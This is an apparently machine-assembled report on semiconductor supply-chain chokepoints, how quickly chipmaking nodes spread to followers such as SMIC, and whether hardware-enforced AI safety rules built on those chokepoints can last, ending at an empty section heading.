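# How Long Semiconductor Chokepoints Last: The Spread of Chipmaking Technology and What It Means for Hardware Enforcement

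## What is a chip chokepoint, and why would AI safety rules rest on one?

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only a few suppliers can perform, so whoever governs them can deny it to everyone else. Advanced chipmaking has several. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the type of machine that prints the newest chips, and only three companies can produce those chips in volume. Governments already use these chokepoints to control exports, mainly to keep advanced chips and the tools for making them out of China.

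Some AI safety proposals would also use chokepoints to enforce rules on AI developers. Large AI models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a chip can carry circuits that check what its owner asks it to do. If every company able to make such chips built in the same checks, developers anywhere would have to accept them or go without the chips. This leverage, the power to impose conditions on chip users by threatening to withhold what a chokepoint supplies, lasts until somebody else learns to perform the same step.

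### How a chip is made

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, a guide on ASML's website (Li, 2023), describes a cycle that begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the wafer. A light-sensitive coating called resist goes on top. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate, and its optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. Where the light falls, the resist becomes soluble and washes away, and an etching machine cuts the exposed pattern into the material beneath. Bombarding chosen parts of the silicon with charged atoms then changes how well those parts conduct, which creates transistors, the switches that do the computing.

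The factory, or fab, repeats this cycle for dozens of layers before a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips. The whole process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months. Chipmakers judge it by yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A good yield is hard to reach because even rare errors add up over so many steps. If each of 1,000 independent steps went right 99.9% of the time, only about 37% of the chips would work.

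Lithography determines how small the transistors can be. The older method uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) in its most advanced form. In the 2000s ASML enabled this method to print finer details by placing water between the lens and the wafer, a technique known as immersion. To print details much finer than immersion allows, a fab has to expose the same layer of the chip several times, and each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error.

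Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. At the 7 nm generation, it can do in one pass what takes three or four with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, but it is very hard to produce. According to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), a laser hits a falling droplet of molten tin twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma hot enough to emit the light. Almost every solid material absorbs EUV light, so the machine must steer it with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

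### Process nodes and their names

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, with a name such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The leading edge is the newest node in volume production at a given date. Mature nodes are older ones that fabs still run in volume, usually 28 nm and above. A commodity node is one that several independent manufacturers in several countries offer in volume.

*The Node Is Nonsense*, Moore's 2020 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes how node names stopped being measurements. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the number in the name matched both the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires. Chipmakers shrank both by about 30% with each generation. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, each new node fitted about twice as many transistors into the same area. In the mid-1990s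 gates began to shrink faster than everything else, and chips at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. By 2011, nothing in Intel's 22 nm node measured 22 nm. Its gates were 26 nm long and its wire half-spacing was 40 nm.

The gap has since widened. An industry roadmap that Moore cites put the 5 nm node at 48 nm between gates and 36 nm between wires. For today's 2 nm node, Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives figures of 48 nm and 22 nm from the Belgian research centre imec. The product of the two spacings, a fair gauge of the smallest area a transistor can occupy, fell by about 39% between the two nodes. It would have fallen by 84% if the node names were true lengths.

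All this complicates measuring how fast a node spreads. Firms may give different names to similar technology: Intel's "10 nm" is closer in density to the "7 nm" of TSMC and Samsung, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. Start dates are also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* dates the start of 2 nm-class production to around mid-2025 for Samsung, November for Intel and December for TSMC, but adds that Samsung's process may be a renamed 3 nm one and that Intel began on development lines. The gaps between firms also change if they are measured from the first products on sale instead of the start of production. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records 2 nm-class devices from Intel and Samsung in the first quarter of 2026 and expected TSMC's first only in the third. The lag, meaning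 the years between the leader's first volume production of a node and a given follower's, could therefore be off by perhaps a year, which matters much more when the lag is three years than when it is fifteen.

Node names still show the order of generations within one firm and roughly which tools a fab needs. OECD's *The chip landscape* puts the threshold for immersion DUV machines at 40 nm and below, and for EUV machines at 5 nm and below. The EUV threshold is less firm, because a fab that accepts lower yields and higher costs can use DUV at smaller nodes than its competitors would find worthwhile.

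### Who does what, and who holds the leading edge

Few companies do all of this work. Designers such as Nvidia own no fabs. Foundries manufacture other companies' designs, and Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Toolmakers supply the machines, and other firms sell the design software. Countries specialise too. The United States accounts for 51% of chip design, 68% of design software and reusable circuit designs, and 47% of manufacturing equipment, but only 10% of wafer fabrication, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). An American rule can therefore apply to chips made in Taiwan or South Korea when American software and tools were used to design and make them.

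TSMC took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), which draws on the same market survey. These shares cover all nodes, and fewer firms compete at the most advanced ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts TSMC's share at about 90% for nodes of 10 nm and below in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest. Tom's Hardware counts only TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge today, and regards the Japanese newcomer Rapidus as unproven.

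In the OECD data, 48 fabs can make logic chips, the kind that compute, at nodes below 20 nm, while 244 can make them at 20 nm and above. China has the largest capacity at 20 nm and above, with 4.23 million wafers a month (converted to 8-inch wafers) compared with Taiwan's 2.48 million. Below 20 nm, China has 0.39 million and Taiwan has 1.55 million. A chokepoint requires more than geographic concentration. Five economies hold nearly 90% of the world's wafer capacity, by the OECD's count, but Japan alone has 73 companies that run fabs, and no government could easily get all of them to impose the same condition of sale.

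The narrowest chokepoint is the EUV machine, which only ASML makes. The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine is racing* reports that ASML plans to build at least 60 of the standard model in 2026, 36% more than the year before. ASML's monopoly took decades to establish. American national laboratories did the early research, and an Intel-led consortium took it over in 1997. By 2014 the industry had spent more than $20 billion, according to an estimate cited by Works in Progress, and still had no commercial machine. Phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019, by which time Nikon, once a larger rival, had dropped out. ASML buys most of its parts from a network of over 5,000 suppliers, so a competitor would have to reproduce much more than ASML itself.

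Nvidia, which has over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs according to Sastry and colleagues, depends on TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC depends on ASML for chipmaking machines. A government with power over ASML can therefore, in principle, set terms for everyone further down the supply chain.

### Rules built into the chip

Hardware enforcement means building rules into chips or devices so that they block forbidden operations or report how they are used. Its appeal is that chips are easier to control than trained models or algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so regulators can count them and sellers can withhold them.

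*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes the most ambitious version. It starts with a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what a program may and may not do. A developer, or an AI working for the developer, then writes a program together with a proof that running it will meet the specification. The paper calls this proof-carrying code. The GPU is provably compliant hardware, which here means that it checks the proof and runs only programs with a valid one. This is an example of a provable contract, which is secure hardware that allows a physical action only after checking that it complies with a specification. Provable contracts could also govern a drone or a DNA synthesis machine. Provable meta-contracts would regulate changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

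The scheme works because finished proofs are quick to check, even though finding them can take an enormous search. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. One checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention is 300 lines of code and can verify proofs from across mathematics. The chip's check therefore works even if the program's author, human or machine, is untrustworthy, because no AI, however capable, can produce a valid proof of something false.

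The proposal is hard to carry out for two reasons. Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect that the powerful systems running on such chips would generally be something else. Someone would first have to convert what the networks have learned into ordinary code. The guarantee also fails if an owner can open the chip and disable the checker. Chips can already erase their cryptographic keys when sensors detect an intrusion, but Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack, which they list as an open problem.

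Tegmark and Omohundro treat chip plants as a chokepoint. They describe a scenario in which a terrorist group has access to advanced AI, with safeguards at each stage of the attack, including that "chip manufacturing plants would not sell GPUs without provable safety checks". They rank GPUs, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains as the next priority after nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. The law they envision would apply to every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware.

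That universality is difficult to achieve. A government doesn't need a chokepoint to make companies on its own territory fit safety checks. But to reach a developer in a country that has rejected the rule, it needs every other source of comparable chips to apply the rule too. With three leading-edge makers, an agreement between the United States, Taiwan and South Korea might be enough. With fifteen makers in ten countries, a single maker selling chips without the checks would let every unwilling buyer avoid them. Tegmark and Omohundro write of global standards that society would agree on. If all the chipmaking countries adopted such standards and followed them, the number of makers would matter much less.

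Research on how to govern AI through the hardware it needs, called compute governance, also includes less demanding mechanisms. Sastry and colleagues discuss physically limiting the links between chips to cap the size of a cluster, enforcing rules remotely through the hardware, and designing chips to permit a risky training run only when several parties consent.

### The decay argument

These mechanisms ask for less proof and less new engineering, but they depend on the same small group of suppliers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the concentration "could change over time", and they list decoupling, the building of separate supply chains to escape control, among the risks of using it. The decay argument turns that caution into a prediction:

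1. The leverage covers only leading-edge production.
2. Every node becomes a commodity node within one to two decades of its first volume production.
3. Hardware enforcement must stay in force for longer than that.
4. Hardware enforcement that rests on this leverage alone therefore fails in time.

This is a hypothesis to test, and it has a gap. By the time today's 2 nm node is a commodity, a newer node will be scarce, and whoever controls it will still have leverage over its users. A developer who wants to avoid the checks will have to use chips ten to twenty years behind the best. The conclusion follows only if those chips, perhaps in much larger numbers, can do the computation the rules are meant to prevent. If chips became twice as good every three years, a developer fifteen years behind would need 32 times as many, which a state might be able to afford but a criminal group might not.

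The first premise would be weakened by a chokepoint lower down the range, and immersion DUV machines are a strong candidate. ASML holds an estimated 98.7% of the market for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), and fabs need them from 40 nm downwards. The leverage therefore extends into the mature nodes at the level of toolmakers, but not at the level of chipmakers, because hundreds of fabs already own their equipment and a machine keeps working after the sale. How far this limits the leverage depends largely on whether the machines keep working without the manufacturer's help. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in April 2026, would ban servicing of immersion machines that five leading Chinese firms already have. Chinese fabs have prepared for such a ban with third-party engineers and grey-market parts. If it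 takes effect, how well their machines run would be direct evidence for or against the premise.

The obvious evidence for the second premise is the record of when the leader and each follower began making past nodes, and how many of the followers were truly independent of one another. That record may not carry over to nodes that require EUV. Commercial EUV production began only in 2018, so no node of this type has yet reached even one decade, the lower end of the range. A Chinese EUV prototype produces the light but had not exposed a wafer when Tom's Hardware reported on it in August 2026. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, though people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 more realistic. With the older immersion technology, SMIC began testing a Chinese machine in 2025 that resembles a model ASML launched in 2008, seventeen years earlier, and volume production has yet to begin. Even if China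 succeeded with EUV, the node would not yet be a commodity, because that requires several independent makers in several countries and China would add only one state-backed follower. GlobalFoundries, a large American foundry, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, which suggests that some nodes may also spread slowly because too few companies expect to profit from them.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the purpose of the safeguard as well as on engineering. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantees of compliant hardware to immutable laws of physics. Such a safeguard has no end date, so the premise holds almost by definition for their proposal. Someone who wants on-chip limits only for the few years until better methods of making AI safe are ready can reject this premise and accept everything else. The relevant evidence is how long the dangerous period is likely to last, how long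 engineers need to develop the mechanisms, and how long the installed base (all the chips already sold and still working) stays useful without them. Development time also reduces the leverage, because followers keep learning while the mechanisms are being designed.

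## How long has each chip generation taken to spread?

The second premise of the decay argument is that every node becomes a commodity in one to two decades. Each node down to 28 nm spread faster than that, with several makers in several countries within ten years of the leader's first volume production. The 7 nm and 5 nm nodes are only about eight and six years old, too young to test the premise, but 7 nm has gained fewer makers in eight years than 14 nm did in five.

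Three dates matter for leverage: when the leader begins volume production, when a follower does, and when the node becomes a commodity. The leader is the only volume producer until the second date. After the third, a few governments can no longer deny the node to anyone just by controlling chipmakers.

### The record, node by node

The table below uses SMIC as the follower because current export controls mainly target China, and SMIC is China's largest foundry. The leader's dates are ranges because the records differ by about a year. WikiChip's *Technology Node*, a wiki page, dates each generation across the whole industry, and Intel usually came first until 14 nm. TSMC's list gives the company's own start dates, which tend to be a year later. For 65 nm and 16 nm, the list gives only the start of risk production, a trial stage in which customers accept unproven yields. The later year in the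 range for 65 nm therefore comes from AnySilicon's *Semiconductor Technology Node History and Roadmap*, a trade website's summary, and the later year for 16 nm comes from TSMC's *Technology Leadership*, part of its 2015 annual report.

The numbers of makers need more caution. AnySilicon lists the firms that introduced each of the older nodes, but from 28 nm onwards the sources name only the first firm to reach production, so the fall from seven to one exaggerates the change. WikiChip lists every firm that has had a process at a node, including firms that have since sold or closed their fabs. The table omits two of WikiChip's entries: GlobalFoundries at 7 nm, because it cancelled that process, and SMIC at 5 nm, because it has not reached that node. The last column counts Intel and the large foundries that have a process at or near the node today, according to TSMC's and OECD data and Tom's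 Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*. These counts are minimums because they leave out firms such as Texas Instruments that make chips mainly for their own products.

| Node | Leader's volume production | SMIC's production | Lag in years | Commodity node by | Makers at first | Makers ever | Makers now, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | no firm date | unknown | 2008 at the latest | 4 | 27 | 6 |
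| 90 nm | 2003–04 | no firm date | unknown | 2008 at the latest | 5 | 19 | 5 |
| 65 nm | 2005–06 | by mid-2008 | 2–3 | 2008 at the latest | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| 45/40 nm | 2007–08 | late 2012 | 4–5 | 2012 at the latest | about 7 | 14 | 5 |
| 28 nm | 2010–11 | 2015 | 4–5 | 2019 at the latest | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 16/14 nm | 2014–15 | late 2019 | 4–5 | arguable | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2023 | 5 | not yet | 1 | 4 | 4 |
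| 5 nm | 2020 | not yet | over 6 | not yet | 1 | 3 | 3 |

SMIC's lag has grown from two or three years at 65 nm to five at 7 nm, and at 5 nm it already exceeds six. Its start dates at 130 nm and 90 nm are uncertain. SMIC began with 180 nm and had a fab for that node by February 2002, about three years after Intel, TSMC and others introduced it.

The older nodes hardly gave anyone a chokepoint. According to AnySilicon, six firms introduced 65 nm in 2006, including Intel and IBM in the United States, TSMC and UMC in Taiwan, and Chartered in Singapore. Some had developed their processes jointly with IBM, so they were not six independent sources. Even so, a government that wanted to impose conditions on buyers of 65 nm chips would have needed at least three other governments to agree almost from the start.

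The 16/14 nm generation is harder to classify. Six firms in four countries have a process at this level, but UMC makes only small volumes, and GlobalFoundries licensed its 14 nm process from Samsung. SMIC's 14 nm line brought in 0.29% of its revenue in 2019, the year it opened. Whether the node counts as a commodity depends on how much a firm must produce to count as a source.

### From near-monopoly to glut at 28 nm

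The 28 nm node has the fullest record and shows how imprecise all these dates are. TSMC dated its first production to 2010, but TechInsights' *A review of TSMC 28nm Process Technology* reports that the firm behind it, which takes chips apart to study them, could not get a production device until mid-2011. TSMC (2011) announced volume production on 24 October of that year, ahead of every other foundry. The first customers included Xilinx and Altera, which can tolerate low yields because they sell programmable chips at high prices in fairly small numbers. A node can therefore be in production for some time before it yields cheap chips in quantity.

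TSMC kept the 28nm market largely to itself for more than two years. As late as February 2014, Nvidia engineer Pangrle (2014) wrote in *28nm Powers TSMC Forward* that TSMC "continues to own the 28nm foundry market".

SMIC reached 28 nm in stages. SMIC (2013) said that its 28 nm process would be ready by the end of that year, and at the end of the year it launched a first shared test run, in which several customers put trial designs on the same wafers. In the press release announcing the run, SMIC still described its services as ending at 40 nm. In August 2015, Electronics360's *SMIC's 28nm Process Puts the Pressure on UMC* (2015) reported that mainstream smartphones were using SMIC's 28 nm chips. According to SMIC, an improved version of the process reached mass production with industry-standard yields only in 2018. SMIC's lag behind the leader at 28 nm was therefore two years measured by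 the first test wafers, four by the first phones and about seven by competitive yield. The last figure is the best guide to when a follower can replace the leader's supply.

By then foundries worldwide had built too much 28 nm capacity, according to SMIC's *招股意向书* (2020), the prospectus for its Shanghai share listing. SMIC's revenue from the node had halved, from 1.63 billion yuan in 2017 to 0.81 billion in 2019, and the chips cost more to make than they sold for. The company moved some of the machines to more profitable nodes. The glut came about eight years after TSMC began volume production and five years after Pangrle's remark.

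Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC cut the price of a 28 nm wafer by roughly 40% in early 2025, from about $2,500 to $1,500, then raised it by about 10% later in the year as its fabs filled up. TSMC, Samsung, UMC, GlobalFoundries and SMIC all make 28 nm chips today, at fabs in East Asia, Singapore and Germany. A rule that depended on withholding 28 nm chips would need all five companies to comply.

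One reason not to generalise from 28 nm is that followers could still use flat transistors. The OECD notes that below 22 nm chipmakers had to switch to FinFETs, in which the channel stands up from the wafer like a fin, and that this made design and production more complex and costly.

### How China caught up, 1986 to 2008

The best-known measurements of a follower's progress come from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. *Export Controls* (2002) found that Chinese chipmaking was 7 to 10 years behind US chipmaking in 1986 and two years behind or less by 2002. An update, *Export Controls* (2008), put China about one generation behind, or one to two years.

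GAO compared the smallest feature size in commercial production in each country, using figures from fabs in China, Intel, a specialist at the University of Maryland and the industry's technology roadmap. It had data for only five points in the period, and those for 2002 were estimates. Feature sizes at that time were still in microns, or thousandths of a millimetre, and GAO counted each reduction of about 28% as a new generation. The number of generations between two feature sizes is then the logarithm of their ratio divided by the logarithm of 1/0.72. Applied to GAO's five pairs of figures, this gives:

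| Point in GAO's series | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1986) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| Second | 3.00 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| Fifth (2002) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

The gap first widened and then closed. The 2008 update dates the rapid narrowing to 1994–2002, so most of the catch-up took eight years rather than sixteen.

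GAO's figures in years are less solid than its figures in generations. It treated two generations as three to four years, so five generations come to between 7.5 and 10 years, close to the figure it gave for 1986. The lag between start dates can differ from this estimate. SMIC's 180 nm line in 2002 came about three years after the first ones elsewhere, rather than two. In 2008 SMIC was making 65 nm chips while American firms made 45 nm ones, and the leaders had begun 65 nm production two to three years earlier, rather than one to two. The leading edge was also disputed. GAO took it to be 130 nm in 2001, but an expert at the US Naval Research Laboratory put worldwide commercial production that year at 180 nm, the size SMIC's new fab was built for.

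A larger weakness is that GAO measured what the best fab in China could make, not what Chinese fabs made in quantity. In 2002, about 87% of China's demand was for chips with features of 0.6 micron or larger, and none of the country's three newest fabs was running at full capacity. An industry association estimate cited by GAO put 82% of Chinese capacity in 2006 at four to seven generations old. Only about 7% of the chips made in China were within one generation of the leading edge. The best fab is what matters to a customer that needs a few special chips, such as a weapons programme, but volume matters much more to a developer that needs tens of thousands of AI chips. In volume production, China was far more than one generation behind.

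### What imported tools and foreign partners explain

Foreign firms supplied most of what made the catch-up possible. Of the eight newest large fabs in China in 2002, five were joint ventures with foreign companies such as Japan's NEC and the Dutch firm Philips, and foreign investors fully funded the other three. SMIC, one of those three, had Taiwanese managers, money from several countries and, according to GAO's table, no Chinese ownership. In 2008 the US Department of Commerce cited such international ownership when it objected to the term "Chinese companies", and GAO agreed to use "companies in China" instead.

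The tools were almost entirely foreign too. In 2006 fabs in China spent about $1.6 billion on foreign equipment, nearly 97% of their equipment spending. No Chinese firm made lithography machines that an advanced fab could use. Two Chinese toolmakers had begun to place advanced machines in SMIC's fabs, but only for testing.

Governments did little to slow this trade. US officials told GAO that their practice was to keep China at least two generations behind, although the departments denied that this was policy. Between 1997 and 2000 they refused licences for only 0.4% of the equipment they reviewed, by value. No other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum in which 33 countries then coordinated such controls, considered China's purchases a concern. In 2001, when an American licence for a machine that makes lithography masks took too long, SMIC cancelled the order and bought from a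 Swedish firm. The record up to 2008 therefore shows how fast chipmaking spreads when toolmakers can sell to almost anyone, and is a poor guide to how fast it spreads when sales are restricted.

However, tools and licences were not enough on their own. SMIC could buy the machines it needed, and it licensed IBM's 45 nm process in December 2007, expecting to start commercial production in 2009. SMIC reported in 2013 that its 40 nm output had begun to grow only in the last quarter of 2012, about five years after the licence. Some of the delay may have been financial, but much of the difficulty in chipmaking comes from the skill needed to get a good yield from equipment that anyone can buy.

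At smaller nodes, a count by country would still have attributed technology to China that no Chinese firm controlled. Before SMIC opened its 14 nm line, foreign firms such as Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and TSMC owned all the capacity in China below 28 nm, according to industry figures in Semiconductor Digest. Much of that capacity made memory chips.

### Two generations behind, and staying there

In later estimates, the gap is no longer closing. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, a study by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, quotes the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson as saying that Chinese companies were two generations behind both ten and five years ago, and "now they're still two generations behind".

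SMIC was two generations behind TSMC in 2014, 2019 and 2024. In 2014 SMIC was making 40 nm chips in volume and TSMC was starting on 20 nm, with 28 nm in between. In 2019 SMIC began making 14 nm chips while TSMC was at 7 nm, with 10 nm in between. In 2024 SMIC was making 7 nm-class chips and TSMC was making 3 nm ones, with 5 nm in between. The gap has probably grown to three generations since then. TSMC started volume production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025, while SMIC's newest process, which appeared in a Huawei phone chip that December, is still equivalent to 7 nm or 6 nm, according to a TechInsights analysis cited by Tom's Hardware.

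A gap that stays constant in generations can grow in years. TSMC reached 10 nm one year after 16 nm, then took two years for each step down to 3 nm and about three years for the step to 2 nm. If generations continue to take three years instead of two, a follower two generations behind will be six years behind instead of four.

It is harder to say why the catch-up stalled. The current export controls did not create the gap, because SMIC was missing its targets long before the United States placed it on a trade blacklist in December 2020. It had already missed its 45 nm date by 2010. In 2013 it hoped to deliver 14 nm technology by mid-2016, but volume production came more than three years after that. The simplest explanation is that the nodes became harder and more expensive while SMIC was still starting from behind. Controls may well have widened the gap since 2020.

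Estimates of the same gap in years vary widely. ITIF puts it at about five years for leading-edge logic chips made in volume, while Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, said ten in January 2024. They differ probably in part because they were measuring different things. SMIC's fabs run largely on imported machines, whereas Gelsinger was speaking of an industry that also has to learn to make the machines. ITIF quotes one commentator who places Chinese toolmakers as many as five generations behind. A Chinese fab that lost all foreign equipment and support would drop back towards the toolmakers' level, so the five-year estimate applies only while China can keep using foreign tools.

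### Rising costs and fewer makers

One reason to expect newer nodes to spread more slowly, even without controls, is that the cost of a fab has risen steeply. In 2002, GAO reported plans for advanced fabs in China at a little over $1 billion each. By 2019, a 28 nm line cost about $5 billion and a 20 nm line up to $10 billion, according to the draft prospectus of Hejian, a Chinese subsidiary of UMC (*招股说明书（申报稿）*, 2019). The newest fabs can cost over $30 billion, according to ITIF.

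Part of this increase comes from building larger fabs, so the cost for a given output is a better measure. UMC's new 22 nm and 28 nm fab in Singapore cost $5 billion for an initial 30,000 wafers a month, or about $167,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. SMIC budgeted $9.06 billion for a 14 nm fab with 35,000 wafers a month, or about $259,000. That is 55% more for wafers of the same size. About four-fifths of SMIC's budget was for buying and installing equipment.

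Followers also earn less from the same kind of wafer. By the time they arrive, the leader has paid off much of its equipment and can cut prices. SMIC lost money on 28 nm partly for this reason. Its research spending reached almost 22% of revenue in 2019. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* reports figures from the market research firm IC Insights for the four big foundries that make chips only for other companies. Between 2014 and 2019, revenue per wafer rose 13% at TSMC but fell 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC. TSMC was the only one of the four with a 7 nm process.

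GlobalFoundries cancelled its 7 nm programme in 2018 and turned to specialised versions of older nodes for cars, radios and low-power devices. Its revenue in 2025 was $6.79 billion. UMC also stopped short of 7 nm. It is developing a 12 nm process with Intel for production in Intel's Arizona fabs in 2027, twelve years after TSMC's 16 nm. This will give customers another seller without adding a fab, because Intel already had the technology and will own the machines.

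WikiChip's lists show the same trend over a longer period. They name 27 firms at 180 nm and 130 nm, 14 at 65 nm, ten at 32 nm and 28 nm, and six at 14 nm. These totals exaggerate the trend because firms have had more time to adopt the older nodes, but the decline remains after allowing for age. In 2019, five years after Intel's first 14 nm chips, six firms had a 14 nm or 12 nm process. Eight years after TSMC's first 7 nm chips, only four firms have a 7 nm or equivalent process, and one of them, SMIC, produces limited quantities, mainly for Huawei.

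Export controls cannot explain why GlobalFoundries and UMC are not among the four firms that make 7 nm chips. Both were free to buy any machine on the market and decided that 7 nm was not worth the money, while SMIC, the firm that the controls target, is one of the four. This matters for the decay argument because its second premise assumes that knowledge and tools will spread until many firms can do what one firm could. At the newest nodes, a firm may have access to both and still choose not to make the chips. Economics alone could then keep 7 nm or 5 nm in the hands of three or four makers for well over two decades.

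The same reasoning is less reassuring than it seems for anyone using a chokepoint as leverage, because a state that does not need a profit can still reach a node that few companies find profitable. Tom's Hardware describes SMIC's expansion as state-backed and largely insulated from commercial returns. High costs may therefore keep a node from becoming a commodity but do little to stop the one follower that a rule most needs to cover.

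### Why capacity at each node is hard to measure

Counting the firms that make chips at a node is a crude way to track its spread. A better measure would be how many wafers each firm makes at each node, and in which country. The OECD tried to assemble such figures in its recent work on chip plants, using one commercial database from the industry association SEMI and two from TechInsights, but found that the data often conflict with each other and with what the companies publish.

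Three sources give different lists of Samsung's processes. At the time of the OECD's study, the company's website offered foundry processes at 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130 and 180 nm. SEMI's database listed production at 3, 8, 9, 11 and 28 nm, and one of the TechInsights databases listed it at 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40 and 65 nm. Only 3 nm and 28 nm appear in all three. For GlobalFoundries, SEMI's database omits the 28 nm process that the company sells and includes a 9 nm process that the company does not list.

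The databases also record individual fabs differently. SEMI gives one feature size per fab, usually the smallest it can make, while TechInsights gives a range with rough shares. A fab listed at 40 nm in SEMI's database may be listed at 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm in TechInsights'. Adding up wafers from SEMI's data therefore credits the whole fab to 40 nm and overstates how far that node has spread. OECD could reduce the error by grouping nodes into ranges, but ranges cannot show who makes 28 nm logic chips. Ranges can also mislead because most of the capacity between 6 nm and 22 nm is in memory fabs, which generally cannot make processors.

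Even an accurate count by node would not show which makers could replace one another. Fabs tune their processes for particular products, so a 40 nm line for radio chips is of little use to a customer who needs 40 nm power-management chips. UMC holds over 90% of the market for one type of 28 nm display chip, according to Tom's Hardware, although four other large foundries also make 28 nm chips. About three-quarters of the fabs that can make mature logic chips can also make other kinds, by the OECD's count, and the databases do not show how those fabs divide their output. Advanced logic is easier to track because 96% of the fabs that make it produce nothing else.

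Chinese fabs account for 0.81 million wafers a month of planned mature logic capacity (in 8-inch equivalents), three times as much as Japan and Germany together. The OECD found none planned in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, and TSMC is converting some of its 40 nm to 90 nm capacity to packaging AI chips. If low prices drive other makers out, capacity at a commodity node could become scarce again, with China controlling the chokepoint.

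Chinese capacity is also the hardest to check. The OECD expects its estimate to be too low, because Chinese firms have little reason to reveal how much they can make while other governments worry about overcapacity. The data firms sometimes updated their records of Chinese fabs only after the press reported new investments in them.

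## How does chipmaking know-how pass from one firm to another?

SMIC started slowly at 40 nm despite having imported machines and a licence from IBM, which suggests that a follower needs more than equipment and documents. Chipmakers have obtained the remaining know-how by training at other firms, hiring their engineers, copying their secrets and taking over orders that began elsewhere. Some know-how comes only from running the process, though firms also learn from their rivals' production. In memory chips, a firm learned about a third as much from each chip a rival made as from each chip it made itself.

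### Buying machines and licensing a process

A fab that buys a machine benefits from what the toolmaker learned while designing it. The fab can print circuits with an ASML machine without knowing how to make the optics. Toolmakers also sell to competing fabs, so a solution to one customer's problem can reach the others in the next model. Fabs in China relied heavily on this channel while catching up. Buying used equipment or, more recently, machines from Chinese toolmakers offers the same kind of shortcut.

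A fab still needs a recipe, meaning the order of the steps and the settings for each one, and it can license one from another firm. The best-documented case is the licence that started Taiwan's chip industry. On 5 March 1976, according to Taiwan Today, Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) signed an agreement with the American electronics company RCA for its CMOS technology, a low-power type of circuit that nearly all processors now use. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* puts ITRI's budget for the deal at $10 million.

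The agreement included training at RCA. The first 19 engineers left in April, and Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) puts the total at more than 30. At four RCA sites they learned mask design, wafer manufacturing, testing and packaging. For *Taiwanese IT Pioneers*, Lin (2011) interviewed one trainee, Robert Tsao, who later ran UMC. Tsao spent two months on production planning and logistics and brought home a full set of RCA's rules, which UMC largely followed. He also recalled that RCA would guarantee the yield only if the Taiwanese plant used the same machines as RCA. Taiwan's public bidding rules made that difficult, and Tsao had to return early to find a way around them.

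The plant began production in 1977 with chips for electronic watches. Within six months its yield had reached 70%, compared with 50% at RCA's own factories, according to Asterisk. Tsao attributed the high yield to new equipment, a low initial target and unusually qualified staff, some with doctorates from Princeton. Even with this yield, ITRI had not caught up with the industry. RCA was the strongest of 14 candidates in CMOS, by Tsao's account, but it was not at the leading edge of chipmaking as a whole. While ITRI was absorbing the process, the main American and Japanese firms moved on to 1.5-micron CMOS.

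The more lasting result was a group of people who knew how to run a fab. UMC grew out of the project in 1980. ITRI then built a second plant, which according to Tsao took five years and $100 million. TSMC started in 1987 with that plant and its 500 to 600 trained staff. Tsao ran a competitor and thought TSMC had received too much help, so his figures may be biased. Still, two of today's largest foundries trace back to one licence from a company that was not at the leading edge. A government that wants to preserve a chokepoint therefore has to watch firms behind the leading edge as well as those at it.

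### Engineers who change employer

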